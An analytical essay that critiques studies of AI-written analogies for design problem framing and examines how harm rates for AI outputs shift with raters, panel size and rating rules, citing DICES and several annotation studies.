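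The coders agreed more easily because the definitions became more literal. An answer counted as adding if it contained any new concept or description. Nearly any full sentence about a four-line problem does that, so their perfect agreement is unsurprising. An answer counted as rejecting only if the participant said directly that some part of the problem was wrong, but people can change their view without saying so. One participant, after reading about a student trying to finish an assignment in a noisy house, decided that the would-be travellers and the student might both be suffering from not getting out enough. Ding and colleagues describe this as reformulating the root problem, but the participant never said that the original obstacle was wrong, and a strict coder could mark the answer as only adding. The true rate of reframing may therefore be somewhat above 10%.

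Ding and colleagues thought the low rate might come from the task and the participants, or from the analogies, which covered many subjects in little detail. *Exploring Creativity in Human-Human-LLM Collaborative Software Design* (2026), a more recent study of people at work, found even less reframing by a language model. The model often helped pairs of designers reach a solution, for instance by defining database tables, but the researchers never saw it reshape the problem or raise a complication. Only the designers did so, sometimes while discussing the model's replies.

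### How many would have added something anyway?

Participants had good reasons to report a change even if the analogy had not prompted one. The question asked for a change, and the answer box carried a warning that the system would reject perfunctory responses, so answering "nothing" could put their payment at risk. They had also just practised adding detail. The opening instructions told them to fill in their own thoughts because the problem contained so little, and gave a worked example about electronic waste that listed local skills, budgets and political will as things to consider.

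The experiment has no control condition. Some people would add something to their problem formulation even without reading an analogy, just because they had a few more minutes to think.

The experiment's results are compatible with the analogies having a small, large or slightly negative effect, depending on how a control group would have answered. Suppose a control group of the same size gave 220 answers, and 165 of them (75%) added something. The analogies would then account for the difference between 185 answers and 165, or about 9 percentage points, instead of the whole 84%. If only half the control answers added something, the analogies would account for 34 points. If 90% did, reading an analogy would have made people slightly less likely to add anything.

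The number of participants is a much smaller problem. With 220 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the share that added something runs from about 79% to 88%, or slightly wider because each person answered twice. For rejecting, it runs from about 7% to 15%. Ten times as many answers would narrow the first interval to roughly 83% to 86%, but would not show what share would have added something without the analogies. In the hypothetical case, a control group of ordinary size would be enough to show that the analogies probably had some effect, since the interval for the 9-point difference would run from about 2 to 17 points.

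Psychologists use the term *demand characteristics* for cues that let participants work out what a researcher hopes to see. This experiment had many such cues. For example, just before the first analogy, participants read on the screen that looking at other problems "can be helpful", and a few minutes later they answered a question about how helpful they had found it.

Some evidence suggests that such cues distort results less than one might fear. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites work by Mummolo and Peterson, who told participants the hypothesis in tests with more than 12,000 people and found that this didn't alter the treatment effects. But a treatment effect is a difference between groups, so eagerness to please cancels out if it raises both groups' scores equally. Ding and colleagues had only one group, so their figures still include any such increase.

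### People add unless someone mentions removing

The question's wording may also have affected the balance between adding and rejecting. In *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (2021), the behavioural scientist Gabrielle Adams and colleagues found that people who want to improve something usually look for things to add. In one task, participants had to make a grid pattern symmetrical by either filling in squares or erasing them. According to Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*, 73 of 94 people added squares and 18 removed them.

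A small change in wording affected how people solved a building problem in an experiment by Adams and colleagues. They asked passers-by to stabilise a Lego building's roof, which rested on one badly placed block. The best solution was to remove the block. Among people told only that each added piece would cost ten cents, 40 of 98 did so, compared with 60 of the 99 who were also told that removing pieces was free.

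Other researchers have found the same tendency, though its strength varies. FORRT's *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports a successful replication in which participants produced 1,155 ideas for adding and 297 for subtracting. *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task* (Juvrud, Myers and Nyström, 2024) only partly replicated the original results and found that children aged nine and ten overlooked subtraction more often than adults did.

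The comparison is only suggestive, because rejecting an assumption differs from removing a Lego block. But the question in the analogy experiment put "add" before "change" and didn't mention dropping anything, which could have raised the figure for adding and lowered the one for rejecting. If the researchers had asked whether any part of the problem as stated was mistaken, more than 10% of answers might have rejected something. A control group given the same question would show how much of each figure was due to the analogies. Measuring the effect of the wording would require a second version of the question.

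### Why the second analogy scored higher

The median helpfulness rating was 3 for the first analogy people saw and 4 for the second, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). If the experiment had ended after one analogy, the main result would have been that people felt neutral about the help.

Ding and colleagues suggest that people need to settle into the task before their ratings are accurate. They cite research on a "relational mindset", a temporary habit of noticing how things relate instead of how they look. In an earlier experiment, people solved word puzzles such as "blindness is to sight as poverty is to what?" and then compared two pictures. The puzzles made them more likely to match a woman receiving food with a squirrel receiving food, instead of with another woman. *Can a relational mindset boost analogical retrieval?* (Goldwater and Jamrozik, 2019) reports that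 the mindset also helped people recall passages with a similar structure, but only if it was encouraged before they read the passages, not when they were already trying to remember them. This fits the 2023 experiment, in which participants had worked through one comparison before they read the second analogy. But the 2019 study measured recall, not whether people found an analogy helpful, and nobody tested the mindset of the 2023 participants.

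In *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?*, Kieran O'Connor and Amar Cheema offer a less flattering explanation: rating gets easier with practice, and people mistake that ease for quality in what they are rating. They asked students to rate ten short stories, one a day, in random order. The 168 students tended to rate each story more highly than the one before without noticing, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make*. Shuffling the stories doesn't remove the effect, because whichever story comes later still benefits.

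The effect is usually small. O'Connor and Cheema also studied university courses, where it took about 20 repeats of a course for the average grade to rise from B+ to A−. A full-point rise from one analogy to the next looks far too big by comparison, but medians on a five-point scale can exaggerate a change. If 54 of 110 people give a 4 or a 5, the median is 3 or lower, but if 57 do, it is at least 4. The published medians therefore don't show how big the rise was.

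A further experiment could distinguish between the explanations. Before seeing their first analogy, some participants would practise comparing problems without rating anything, and others would practise rating something unrelated. If only the comparison practice raised the analogies' ratings, the mindset explanation would be more plausible.

How to interpret a rating depends on its place in the sequence. The median of 3 is probably the better guide to how designers would rate an AI-written analogy the first time they try one, while the 4 may be the better guide for those who use them regularly. Both figures exclude the 13 people who didn't finish the second round. If some of them left because they found the exercise pointless, the ratings are a little too favourable.

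### What went with a high rating

Answers that contained a change tended to have higher helpfulness ratings, but the correlation was only 0.27, so whether an answer contained a change accounts for about 7% of the variation in ratings (0.27 squared). The correlation also doesn't show that the change made the analogy feel helpful. A conscientious participant might both write a fuller answer and give a kinder rating, and enjoying the analogy might lead someone to write more.

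People who rejected part of the problem rated the analogies about as helpful as people who didn't (correlation 0.01). Only 23 answers involved rejecting, so this estimate is rough, and the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.12 to 0.14. At the top of that range, people who rejected something would have given ratings nearly half a standard deviation higher than the rest, so the result rules out a strong link but not a moderate one.

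Helpfulness ratings are therefore a poor way to find analogies that lead people to reframe a problem. Keeping the top-rated quarter of the 108 analogies would select the ones people liked and slightly favor those that prompted extra detail, but it would do little or nothing to favor those that led to reframing.

The screener's predictions were no better a guide, since their correlation with the in-use ratings was −0.03. Ding and colleagues suggest that the screener may have been a poor judge, or that it may be impossible to tell how useful an analogy is without trying it. They add that people may be able to predict what will help themselves but not what will help others.

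The wording of the rating question is another possible explanation. Participants rated how helpful they found it "to compare your problem situation with the analogous one", which concerns the activity at least as much as the analogy. Someone could answer "helpful" after reading a poor analogy because the exercise had made them think. One participant called the analogies "a bit random and not the best fit" but said they had offered a slightly different angle. If many people answered this way, good and bad analogies would get similar ratings, and no screener could have predicted which ones people would rate higher.

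The missing correlation also casts doubt on how Ding and colleagues chose their prompt, which was the one whose analogies the screener liked best. If the screener's opinion was unrelated to helpfulness in use, participants might have been just as pleased with analogies from the prompt without an example, which the screener liked least. Testing analogies from each prompt with a small group of participants would have been a better way to choose.

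### Later studies with a comparison

Some later studies included a comparison, though not always a well-controlled one. For *Unlocking Scientific Concepts* (2025), two school teachers each taught one class with analogies written by a language model and another without. One teacher reported that the class with analogies scored nearly 20% higher on a ten-question homework. The other saw no clear difference in how well the classes understood simple concepts. Each teacher had only one class of each kind, and classes differ for many reasons, so the homework difference might have appeared without the analogies. The teachers also knew which class had received the analogies when they described how attentive the pupils had been.

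*BioSpark* (2025) presents a tool that suggests design ideas based on plants and animals. Each participant used both the tool and a realistic alternative, ChatGPT together with AskNature, a website of examples from biology. This kind of comparison can show whether a designer is better off with the new tool than with what is already available. Because the tool had many other features, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the analogies, a question the researchers left for later.

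Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, ran a much larger and more tightly controlled experiment. They randomly assigned 140 people to one of two tasks. People in one group received an everyday product, such as a backpack, and a randomly chosen source of inspiration, such as a cactus. They had to describe a property of the cactus and turn it into a new feature for the backpack. People in the other group received the same products without a source, and had to think of an unmet need and a feature that would meet it. Each person did this for ten products, so each group produced 700 ideas. Seven language models also did both tasks.

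Liu and colleagues recruited 1,002 raters who hadn't created any of the ideas. About ten raters scored each idea from 1 to 5 for originality, feasibility, usefulness and whether it deserved investment. A language model had first rewritten all the ideas as short product descriptions that mentioned neither the source nor the need, so raters couldn't tell from the wording which task an idea came from, or easily guess whether a person had written it.

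People's ideas scored 2.93 for originality with a random source and 2.57 without one. The confidence intervals are narrow and far apart, which is good evidence that the two tasks led to different results. The language models' ideas were more original than people's in both tasks, but on average the random source did not make them more original. The distance between the two items in a pair mattered for both people and models. Pairing a car with an octopus led one person to a car that climbs and swims on eight tentacles, while pairing a trainer with a sofa mostly led to more cushioning. When Liu and colleagues looked only at the more distant half of the pairs, the two best models also benefited from the random source.

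Like the analogy experiment, this one had no group that worked without help. The other group had to think about unmet needs, which probably steered people towards sensible, familiar improvements. Part of the 0.36-point gap may come from this task making their ideas less original. A third group, asked only to invent a new feature, would have shown how large this effect was.

Separate scores for originality and usefulness showed that some highly original ideas were not very useful, which a single rating would have hidden. Liu and colleagues compared the most original tenth of people's ideas with the most original tenth of the models' ideas. Among ideas inspired by random sources, the two groups were equally original, but people's ideas scored 0.81 points lower for usefulness. One person, given a desk and a pickle, proposed a green desk that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed.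 The idea scored 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for usefulness. That person could still have sincerely called the pickle very helpful, because it had supplied the whole idea.

People's ideas seem to have been less useful when they borrowed how the source looked instead of how it worked. Given a car and a pickle, many people proposed bumpy green paint, while a language model proposed tiny capsules of brine that would seal scratches. One of the researchers scored all 1,400 ideas prompted by a random source on whether they borrowed its appearance or its mechanism, and people's ideas that borrowed a mechanism tended to be more useful. A single coder's scores need confirming, but the pattern agrees with decades of earlier research on analogies.

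This could be an advantage for analogies like GPT-3's, which stated the other problem's goal and obstacle, so readers didn't have to work out for themselves what a farmer and a travel agent had in common. However, Liu and colleagues supplied single words and phrases, and measured product ideas rather than changes to a problem formulation. Their result makes it more plausible that distant analogies can change what people produce, but it doesn't make up for the lack of a control group in the 2023 experiment. A direct test would give one group AI-written analogies, another random words and a third only extra time, then ask all three the same question about the problem.

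### Analogies that don't fit

An analogy can also be persuasive and wrong. Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam (2026) studied this danger in *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, published in Strategy Science. They had 199 business students read two stories. One was Duncker's tumour puzzle. The other, about dolphins, illustrated survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that survived. Each student then tackled either a problem about supplying a factory, which the tumour story could help solve, or a personnel problem, which the dolphin story could help solve. Everyone therefore had one relevant story and one irrelevant one. Some students were also told that one of the stories could help, but not which one.

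Only 6% of students solved the factory problem without the hint, and 9% solved it with the hint. For the personnel problem, 20% solved it without the hint and 37% with it. With about 50 students in each group, the confidence interval for this 17-point gap runs from roughly −1 to 34 points, which includes zero.

Sen and colleagues then distinguished *recall*, how often students used an analogy when it fitted their problem, from *precision*, how often the analogies they used did fit. Without a hint, 13 of the 59 students with the personnel problem said they had used the dolphin story, a recall of 22%. None of the 48 students with the factory problem used it by mistake, so its precision was 100%. Recall and precision were both lower for the tumour story, which three students used correctly and four used wrongly. Students missed most of the useful analogies but didn't often adopt a useless one.

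Eight language models took the same test. For most of them, the hint raised recall of fitting stories from almost zero to about 100%, but they also applied stories that didn't fit. Sen and colleagues suspect a demand effect, in which a model treats the suggestion that a story *can* help as an instruction to use one. The models designed to reason step by step made fewer of these mistakes, and newer models may make fewer still.

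But their mistakes were harder to spot. Given the personnel problem, several reasoning models applied the tumour story's idea of splitting one strong beam into many weak ones, and answered that each department needed its own training programme. The argument is coherent and sounds like ordinary business advice, but it does not account for the survivorship bias that caused the problem.

Sen and colleagues could identify this as a mistake because they had designed the problem around a known solution. The students worked without AI help, so the study doesn't show whether people would have accepted the models' analogies. The 2023 experiment had no correct answer to compare with. A participant who read an analogy that fit just as badly could have added a detail about departments, rated the analogy 4, and counted towards both main results.

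## Harm ratings and the effect of who is asked

Five screeners also read all 108 analogies from Ding and colleagues' experiment and flagged those they considered potentially harmful. The most lenient flagged 1, two flagged 2 each, another flagged 10 and the strictest flagged 27. The paper's abstract gives an upper bound of about 25% for potentially harmful output, but other reasonable ways of combining the same judgments give figures as low as 2%.

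### One set of flags, several harm rates

Three of the screeners belonged to the research team and two were research assistants. They looked for stereotypes that a designer might carry into a solution, ideas that could lead someone to break the law, and content that could distress a reader. They tried above all not to miss anything, so a flag meant only that an analogy might harm someone.

| Rule | Count | Rate |
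|---|---|---|
| At least one screener flagged it | 28 of 108 analogies | 26% |
| At least two screeners flagged it | 10 of 108 analogies | 9% |
| A majority (three or more) flagged it | 2 to 4 of 108 analogies | 2–4% |
| Average screener | 42 flags in 540 judgements | 8% |

The 26% is an *any-flag rate*, the share of items that at least one evaluator flagged as harmful. Ding and colleagues don't give a majority figure, but their counts narrow it down. Eighteen analogies had exactly one flag, and the other ten shared the remaining 24. Each of those ten had at least two flags, which accounts for 20 of the 24. Since no analogy can have more than five flags, the other four flags must belong to between two and four analogies, each of which had at least three flags in total.

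The any-flag rate depends heavily on one person. The strictest screener flagged 27 of the 28 flagged analogies and was the only one to flag 17 or 18 of them. Without this screener, 10 or 11 flagged analogies remain, and the rate falls to about 10%. Leaving out any of the other four would change the count by one at most. The strictest screener may still have been right, since a careful reader can notice problems that several hasty readers miss. Ding and colleagues list the five counts in ascending order without matching them to people, so readers can't tell whether the strict judgements came from the research team or from the assistants.

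### Why more screeners find more harm

The 26% figure is an upper bound only on what these five people flagged, so the true rate could be higher. A sixth screener might flag some of the remaining 80 analogies but couldn't remove someone else's flag, so the share flagged by at least one person can only stay level or rise as a panel grows.

A simple formula gives an idea of how fast. Suppose each screener flags a share p of the items. The chance that one screener passes an item is 1 − p, and the chance that k screeners all pass it is (1 − p)^k. The share of items with at least one flag is therefore:

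1 − (1 − p)^k

The average screener flagged 7.8% of the analogies. At that rate, five screeners together would flag 33% of the analogies, ten would flag more than half and twenty would flag 80%, although the analogies would be no more harmful.

The formula assumes that every item is equally likely to be flagged and that screeners flag items independently of one another. Here, the screeners tended to flag the same analogies, so the formula predicts 36 flagged analogies when the actual number was 28. Overlap like this slows the rise but can't reverse it. The formula also treats all screeners as equally strict. Five screeners like the two who flagged 2 analogies each would give a rate of 9%, and five like the strictest would give 76%.

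An any-flag rule suits a first filter, where someone will recheck each flagged item and a false alarm takes a few minutes to clear. It is a poor way to compare two tools unless the same people judged both. The average screener's rate doesn't depend on the size of the panel but still depends on how strict its members are. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), for example, two people labelled the same pairs of prompts and AI answers. One marked 103 pairs as harmful and the other marked 161.

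### Upsetting to read or harmful to use

Of the ten analogies with two or more flags, the researchers classed eight as upsetting, one as biased and one as illegal. The upsetting ones included refugees with no money, a woman trying to leave an abusive partner, a mother who couldn't afford baby formula and three difficult pregnancies. The biased one described African villagers who had to fetch water from a river full of crocodiles. The illegal one was about a bootlegger in the 1920s.

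Upsetting content harms people when they read it, while the harm from the other two kinds depends on what the reader does next. The bootlegger analogy would distress few people and is dangerous only if it leads a designer to a solution that breaks the law. The analogy to the mother who can't afford formula may upset a reader but is unlikely to make anyone's design worse. It may even help someone working on food insecurity, one of the six design problems. Ding and colleagues point out that problems worth solving often involve upsetting situations.

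Some harm from use falls outside all three categories. One participant drew on an analogy about a farmer and pesticides, which was not biased, illegal or upsetting, and blamed the travel agency's trouble on wages. If that idea was wrong, an agency that acted on it could take out a loan it didn't need.

Distress is easier to study, because researchers can ask readers about it directly. People may overestimate how distressed others would be. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate how harmful they found AI-generated images and how harmful they thought others would find them. On average, people expected others to find the images more harmful than they found them themselves. If the five screeners thought the same way, their flags exaggerate how many designers would be upset. However, people who volunteer to look at potentially harmful images may be less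 easily upset than most.

### A hundred people judge the same conversations

Five academics and students can't represent everyone who might use an AI tool. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports ratings from 123 people in the United States from a mix of age and ethnic groups. Everyone judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Most projects of this kind use three to five raters per conversation.

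The raters answered 16 detailed questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. If a rater answered yes to any of them, the researchers counted that person's rating as unsafe. By this rule, 33% of the ratings were unsafe, just over 60% were safe and the rest were unsure.

This is an any-flag rule applied to questions instead of people, and the arithmetic is the same. If a rater had a 2.5% chance of answering yes to each of 16 questions, and the answers were independent, the rater would label a reply unsafe a third of the time. Real answers aren't independent, because one vile reply can get several yes answers, but a longer list of questions still tends to produce a higher harm rate.

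Experts and the public disagreed about which conversations were unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues compared the raters' majority vote with the label from an in-house safety expert, which five other experts had checked. The two differed on 34% of the conversations. In 30%, or about 105 conversations, the expert rated the conversation unsafe and the majority rated it safe. The reverse happened in 4%. The experts may have spotted dangers that the public missed, but they also write the company's rating guidelines, whose standards the public may not share.

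Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. According to the published totals, 14 of those 19 were men, so the quality check also changed the panel's gender make-up. A rater who sincerely thought all 350 conversations were unsafe would give the same labels as one who carelessly clicked "unsafe" every time. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere beliefs from careless answers needs more work.

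Even a panel this large may not be excessive. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) used DICES to estimate how many raters per item make a comparison between AI systems reliable. On one measure, the best number was 40 if the analysis ignored that the same people had rated many items, and 100 if it took this into account. A strict rater is strict across conversations, so averaging out that strictness requires more raters rather than more conversations.

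### Seventeen pairs of students

Asking evaluators to reach a joint decision hides their disagreements. Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, had 17 pairs of graduate students compare three small language models. Each pair sent about 60 prompts to all three models, then agreed on a harm rating for every answer. The researchers took the prompts from conversations published by Bai and colleagues, looking for ones likely to trigger harmful answers. Across 984 prompts, the students rated 58% of Mistral's answers as harmful, 61% of MPT's and 49% of StableLM's.

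Since the students submitted only joint ratings, nobody can calculate how often the two students in a pair initially agreed. A joint rating of "harmful" could mean that both saw harm immediately or that one gave in to the other. Pairs rated answers to different prompts, but the researchers assigned the prompts at random, so publishing each pair's harm rate would at least show how much strictness varied. If one pair had called 80% of answers harmful and another 30%, chance differences in their prompts would be unlikely to explain the gap.

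Two experts from the research team rated five prompts from each pair as a check. The students' rankings were about as similar to the experts' (0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1) as to those of an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.67). But the AI models that Atil and colleagues tested as judges all rated fewer answers harmful than the students did, so replacing people with these models would have lowered the harm rates.

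The comparison between the three small models is more trustworthy than the percentages, because every pair rated all three, so a strict pair would have raised all three rates. But StableLM's lower rate doesn't necessarily mean it was better at telling which requests are harmful. A model can also get a low rate because its answers are too nonsensical to help someone planning a robbery. All three models produced repetitive or nonsensical answers, but Mistral did so less often than the others, and its answers sometimes included detailed guidance for harmful acts.

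Students gave harmless answers a 0 and ranked the rest from 1 (least harmful) to 3, without ties. A 1 could therefore mean the least harmful of three harmful answers or the only harmful answer. Atil and colleagues average these numbers, which mixes the two meanings.

### Disagreement as error

Some of the safety test developers interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) saw low agreement among raters as a fault to fix, while others thought it reflected real differences of opinion about safety.

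A harm rate that changes with the raters can be criticized for measuring the raters as well as the outputs. Some disagreements between raters also come from mistakes. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) lists inattention, unclear guidelines and administrative errors as causes that researchers can find and correct.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, found mistakes of this sort in DICES. They had a language model list what each conversation contained, such as a request for advice or a change of subject by the chatbot. For each rater, they then looked for simple rules that predicted which conversations that person would call unsafe, and compared these with rules fitted to the experts' labels.

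Raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's last reply, but some tended to call a conversation unsafe when the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot had replied safely. This mistake is understandable, because Aroyo and colleagues describe most of the questions as asking what the *conversation* contains. Clearer instructions would probably remove much of this disagreement without losing useful information.

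Other differences came from gaps in the instructions. Some raters objected when the chatbot responded to a harmful remark by changing the subject or asking a friendly follow-up question instead of challenging it. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the guidelines didn't clearly cover them. Rewriting the guidelines would produce more agreement, but someone would first have to decide whether changing the subject is an acceptable response.

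Agreement among trained raters can also be misleading, because they may have learned the same rules and share the same blind spots. In Rastogi and colleagues' study, raters trained in safety policy passed many images that the larger and more varied panel found biased. The calculation treats the panel's view as correct, so the result doesn't prove the trained raters wrong, but it does show that following a policy closely can give different results from asking the public.

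How much of the disagreement between raters is error remains uncertain. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that pure error explains fewer than a quarter of the disagreements in two collections of ratings. Both collections record which answers people preferred, so the share could be quite different for harm ratings.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling errors into those caused by a difficult item, an evaluator's lasting tendencies or a passing lapse. The gap between 1 flag and 27 is far too big for passing lapses to explain, so the five screeners must have had different standards. Any particular flag could still be a slip, which a single reading can't show, and one way to check is to ask the same screeners twice. If the strictest screener flagged mostly the same analogies a month later, the flags would deserve more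 weight. Chew and colleagues tested their method on judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, and it has not yet been shown to work on judgements of harm.

### Disagreement as information

Disagreements between raters are worth keeping even if some of the raters are wrong. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), which deals with medical answers, points out that a wide spread of ratings can mean only some of the experts have noticed a danger. If one doctor in five knows that two drugs interact badly, a majority vote will approve the answer that combines them.

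In other cases, competent people may have different standards. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes and then scored each answer on eight scales. Agreement on each scale was between 0.09 and 0.30, on a measure where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.4 usually counts as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide and hallucinations than about answers on attention disorders.

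In interviews afterwards, one psychiatrist said they always asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold answer would make people close the chat and not seek help. The third focused most on culture and on how little an AI knows about the user's life. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists were applying different but coherent philosophies, and that averaging their scores produces a standard none of them holds.

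That conclusion is plausible but goes further than the evidence. The only evidence for each philosophy is one person's account, given after the ratings were finished, and people often can't report accurately why they made a judgement. Jafari and colleagues also describe the harm scales in two opposite ways, with 5 as the best score in one place and the most harmful in another. The third psychiatrist's high scores on these scales could therefore mean that the answers seemed especially dangerous or especially safe.

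The largest disagreement, over how well an answer made its limits clear, also looks easier to reduce than they suggest. The third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 because they didn't explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. The first was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Two yes-or-no questions, one about the reminder and one about the referral, would probably have brought the psychiatrists much closer together. Whoever runs the service would still have to decide whether every answer should carry a reminder.

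People's backgrounds might also lead them to apply different standards. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) examined eight sets of safety ratings, including a second part of DICES with raters from India and the United States. On average, age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity explained about 5% of the variation between raters, and cultural region explained about another 5%. The effect of culture was statistically clear in most of the datasets. About nine tenths of the variation was between people in the same categories, so a panel with the right mix of backgrounds could still be unusually strict or lenient.

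Small average differences can hide large differences on particular items. Saakyan and colleagues divided raters into four broad cultural groups and found that, for about 10% of items, a majority in exactly one group would probably call the item unsafe. All five raters from more traditional countries flagged one such item, a scornful comment about the Catholic Church, but none of the eight from more secular countries did.

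Part of that 10% is probably chance. The method accepted groups with as few as three raters. If two groups were each evenly split on an item, with no cultural difference between them, panels of three from each would still make the item look culturally sensitive about 22% of the time. Larger panels don't solve this for items so close to an even split, because a slight lead in one group is enough. When Saakyan and colleagues required a probability of 70% instead of 50%, the share of sensitive items fell to about 3%. They call their results a rough estimate.

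Researchers have proposed several alternatives to a simple majority vote. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES called some conversations unsafe when the overall majority did not. They suggest adding each group's distinctive rules to the majority's, so that a conversation counts as unsafe if any group objects. This protects minorities from being outvoted, but the harm rate can only rise as researchers add more groups, and a model trained on such labels might refuse many reasonable requests.

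*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses raters' backgrounds to separate careless answers from sincere ones. It discards noisy ratings but keeps disagreements between groups with different backgrounds. In tests on artificial data, it recovered the true labels better than traditional ways of combining ratings. It may work less well on real disagreements about safety. If most of the variation is between individuals within the same group, a sincere rater with an unusual view could easily look careless.

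Evaluators don't need to agree about some kinds of harm. If a study plan gets the law wrong, someone can look up the law. If an analogy upsets one reader in ten, a single verdict of "harmful" or "harmless" will be wrong for somebody, and the proportion of readers it upsets is more useful. Rastogi and colleagues handled this well in their study by showing raters the text prompt first and letting them choose whether to see the image. A tool for designers could offer the same choice before showing an analogy about refugees or an abusive relationship.

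## Controlled experiments on problem framing: AI rated helpful, results no better

Everyone in Ding and colleagues' 2023 experiment read AI-written analogies, so nobody could tell how many people would have changed their view of the problem without them. Later experiments compared people who worked with AI and people who worked without it. In one with 280 designers, those who used AI rated it fairly well, but experts found no clear difference between their work and the work of designers who hadn't used it.

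Many evaluations could not have shown that people rated AI helpful but got no better results, because they did not assess the results. Cox, Djernæs and van Berkel (2025) reviewed 173 evaluations of software for creative work and found that 90% measured the user's experience, but only 54% measured the quality of what people made.

### Four groups and one template

Shin and colleagues recruited 456 people with design backgrounds through Prolific and a similar site, and included 280 of them in the analysis. Each person received one of three problems. In the first, an office's staff had always eaten lunch together but had become too large a group to agree on where to go. The second was about accidents among elderly delivery drivers, and the third was about smokers dropping cigarette butts in the street.

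The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or to use OpenAI's GPT-4o in one of three ways. In the direct group, people pressed a button and GPT-4o suggested new frames for the problem. In the structured group, GPT-4o worked through Dorst's nine steps on screen, and people could read, replace or add to what it wrote at each step. In the free-form group, people chatted with ChatGPT however they liked.

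Everyone wrote frames in Dorst's template, using it to describe what would follow if people approached the original problem as if it were a different one. For the lunch problem, one participant suggested treating the choice as a game, with points for trying new places. Experts rated this high for novelty and usefulness. They rated a rota for choosing the restaurant as useful but not novel, and lunch at separate desks over Zoom as novel but not useful.

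The template made it harder for a fluent writer or chatbot to score well on style alone. But it also prompted people working alone to look at the problem differently, so the experiment compared AI help with a good paper exercise rather than with no help. Filling in the template didn't guarantee a reframing. For example, the lunch rota fits the template but is an ordinary solution to the original problem.

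Each participant wrote two frames and chose a favourite, and 15 experts rated the favourites. The experts were participants who had done well in a quiz about reframing. Each expert rated 36 frames by other people, drawn equally from the four groups, without knowing which group a frame came from. That makes 540 ratings for 280 frames, or just under two per frame.

Shin and colleagues found no significant difference in the experts' ratings of novelty or usefulness between people working alone and AI users, whether they pooled the AI groups or tested each one separately. Of the 218 AI users, 93 reported trouble building on the AI's ideas, most often because the ideas weren't novel.

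### What the Creativity Support Index measures

Shin and colleagues used the Creativity Support Index, a questionnaire for people who have just used a tool for creative work, to measure how helpful people found the AI. Cherry and Latulipe (2014), in *Quantifying the Creativity Support of Digital Tools through the Creativity Support Index*, modelled the index on a NASA questionnaire about workload.

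The index covers six factors, including exploration and enjoyment, with two statements about each. Users rate their agreement with each statement from 0 to 10. One statement about exploration, for example, is that it was easy to explore many different ideas. Users then compare all 15 pairs of factors and choose which factor in each pair matters more for the task. Each factor's score is weighted by the number of times the user chose it, so a tool loses little for lacking something the user didn't need.

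An invented designer might answer like this:

| Factor | Two ratings added together | Times chosen | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 15 | 5 | 75 |
| Results worth the effort | 12 | 4 | 48 |
| Expressiveness | 11 | 3 | 33 |
| Enjoyment | 14 | 2 | 28 |
| Immersion | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Collaboration with other people | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 192. Dividing by 3 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 100 and gives this designer's tool a score of 64.

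The average scores in Shin and colleagues' experiment were 64.3 for the direct group, 64.9 for the structured group and 61.0 for the free-form group, with no significant difference between them. Shin and colleagues count these scores as good support, and say that the index's creators define good support as 50 to 90.

Cherry and Latulipe were less generous. They compared the scale to school grades, with an A above 90 and an F below 50, and gave about 82 and 88 as examples of a good score, a B. By that analogy, a score in the low 60s is probably closer to a D. In their own small trials, Google Docs scored 88 for writing stories together, Photoshop 84 for editing photographs and a sketching app 65. They warn that scores depend on the task and the user's skill as well as the tool, so these comparisons are only rough. "Moderately supportive" would be a safer description of GPT-4o's scores than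 "good".

The scores also lack a baseline. Shin and colleagues didn't give the questionnaire to people working alone because it asks about a tool, which they considered inapplicable. But Cherry and Latulipe include pen and paper in their examples of creativity support tools, and the people working alone could have rated their template. If the template alone had also scored 63, the AI's scores would not be evidence that it had helped.

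None of the 12 statements addresses whether the user would have done worse without the tool. A designer can truthfully report enjoying the AI, exploring many ideas with it and being satisfied with the result, even if they could have written an equally good frame alone. The moderate scores are therefore compatible with the lack of a clear improvement in quality.

### No evidence of a benefit, or no benefit?

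Shin and colleagues conclude in their abstract that using language models in problem reframing has no benefit. Their title, *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing*, is closer to what the experiment can support. A non-significant result is compatible with no difference, but it may also be compatible with a worthwhile benefit.

The sizes of the two groups show how large a difference the experiment could have missed. With 62 people working alone and 218 using AI, the 95% margin of error for the difference between their averages, in standard deviations, is about:

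1.96 × √(1/62 + 1/218) = 0.28

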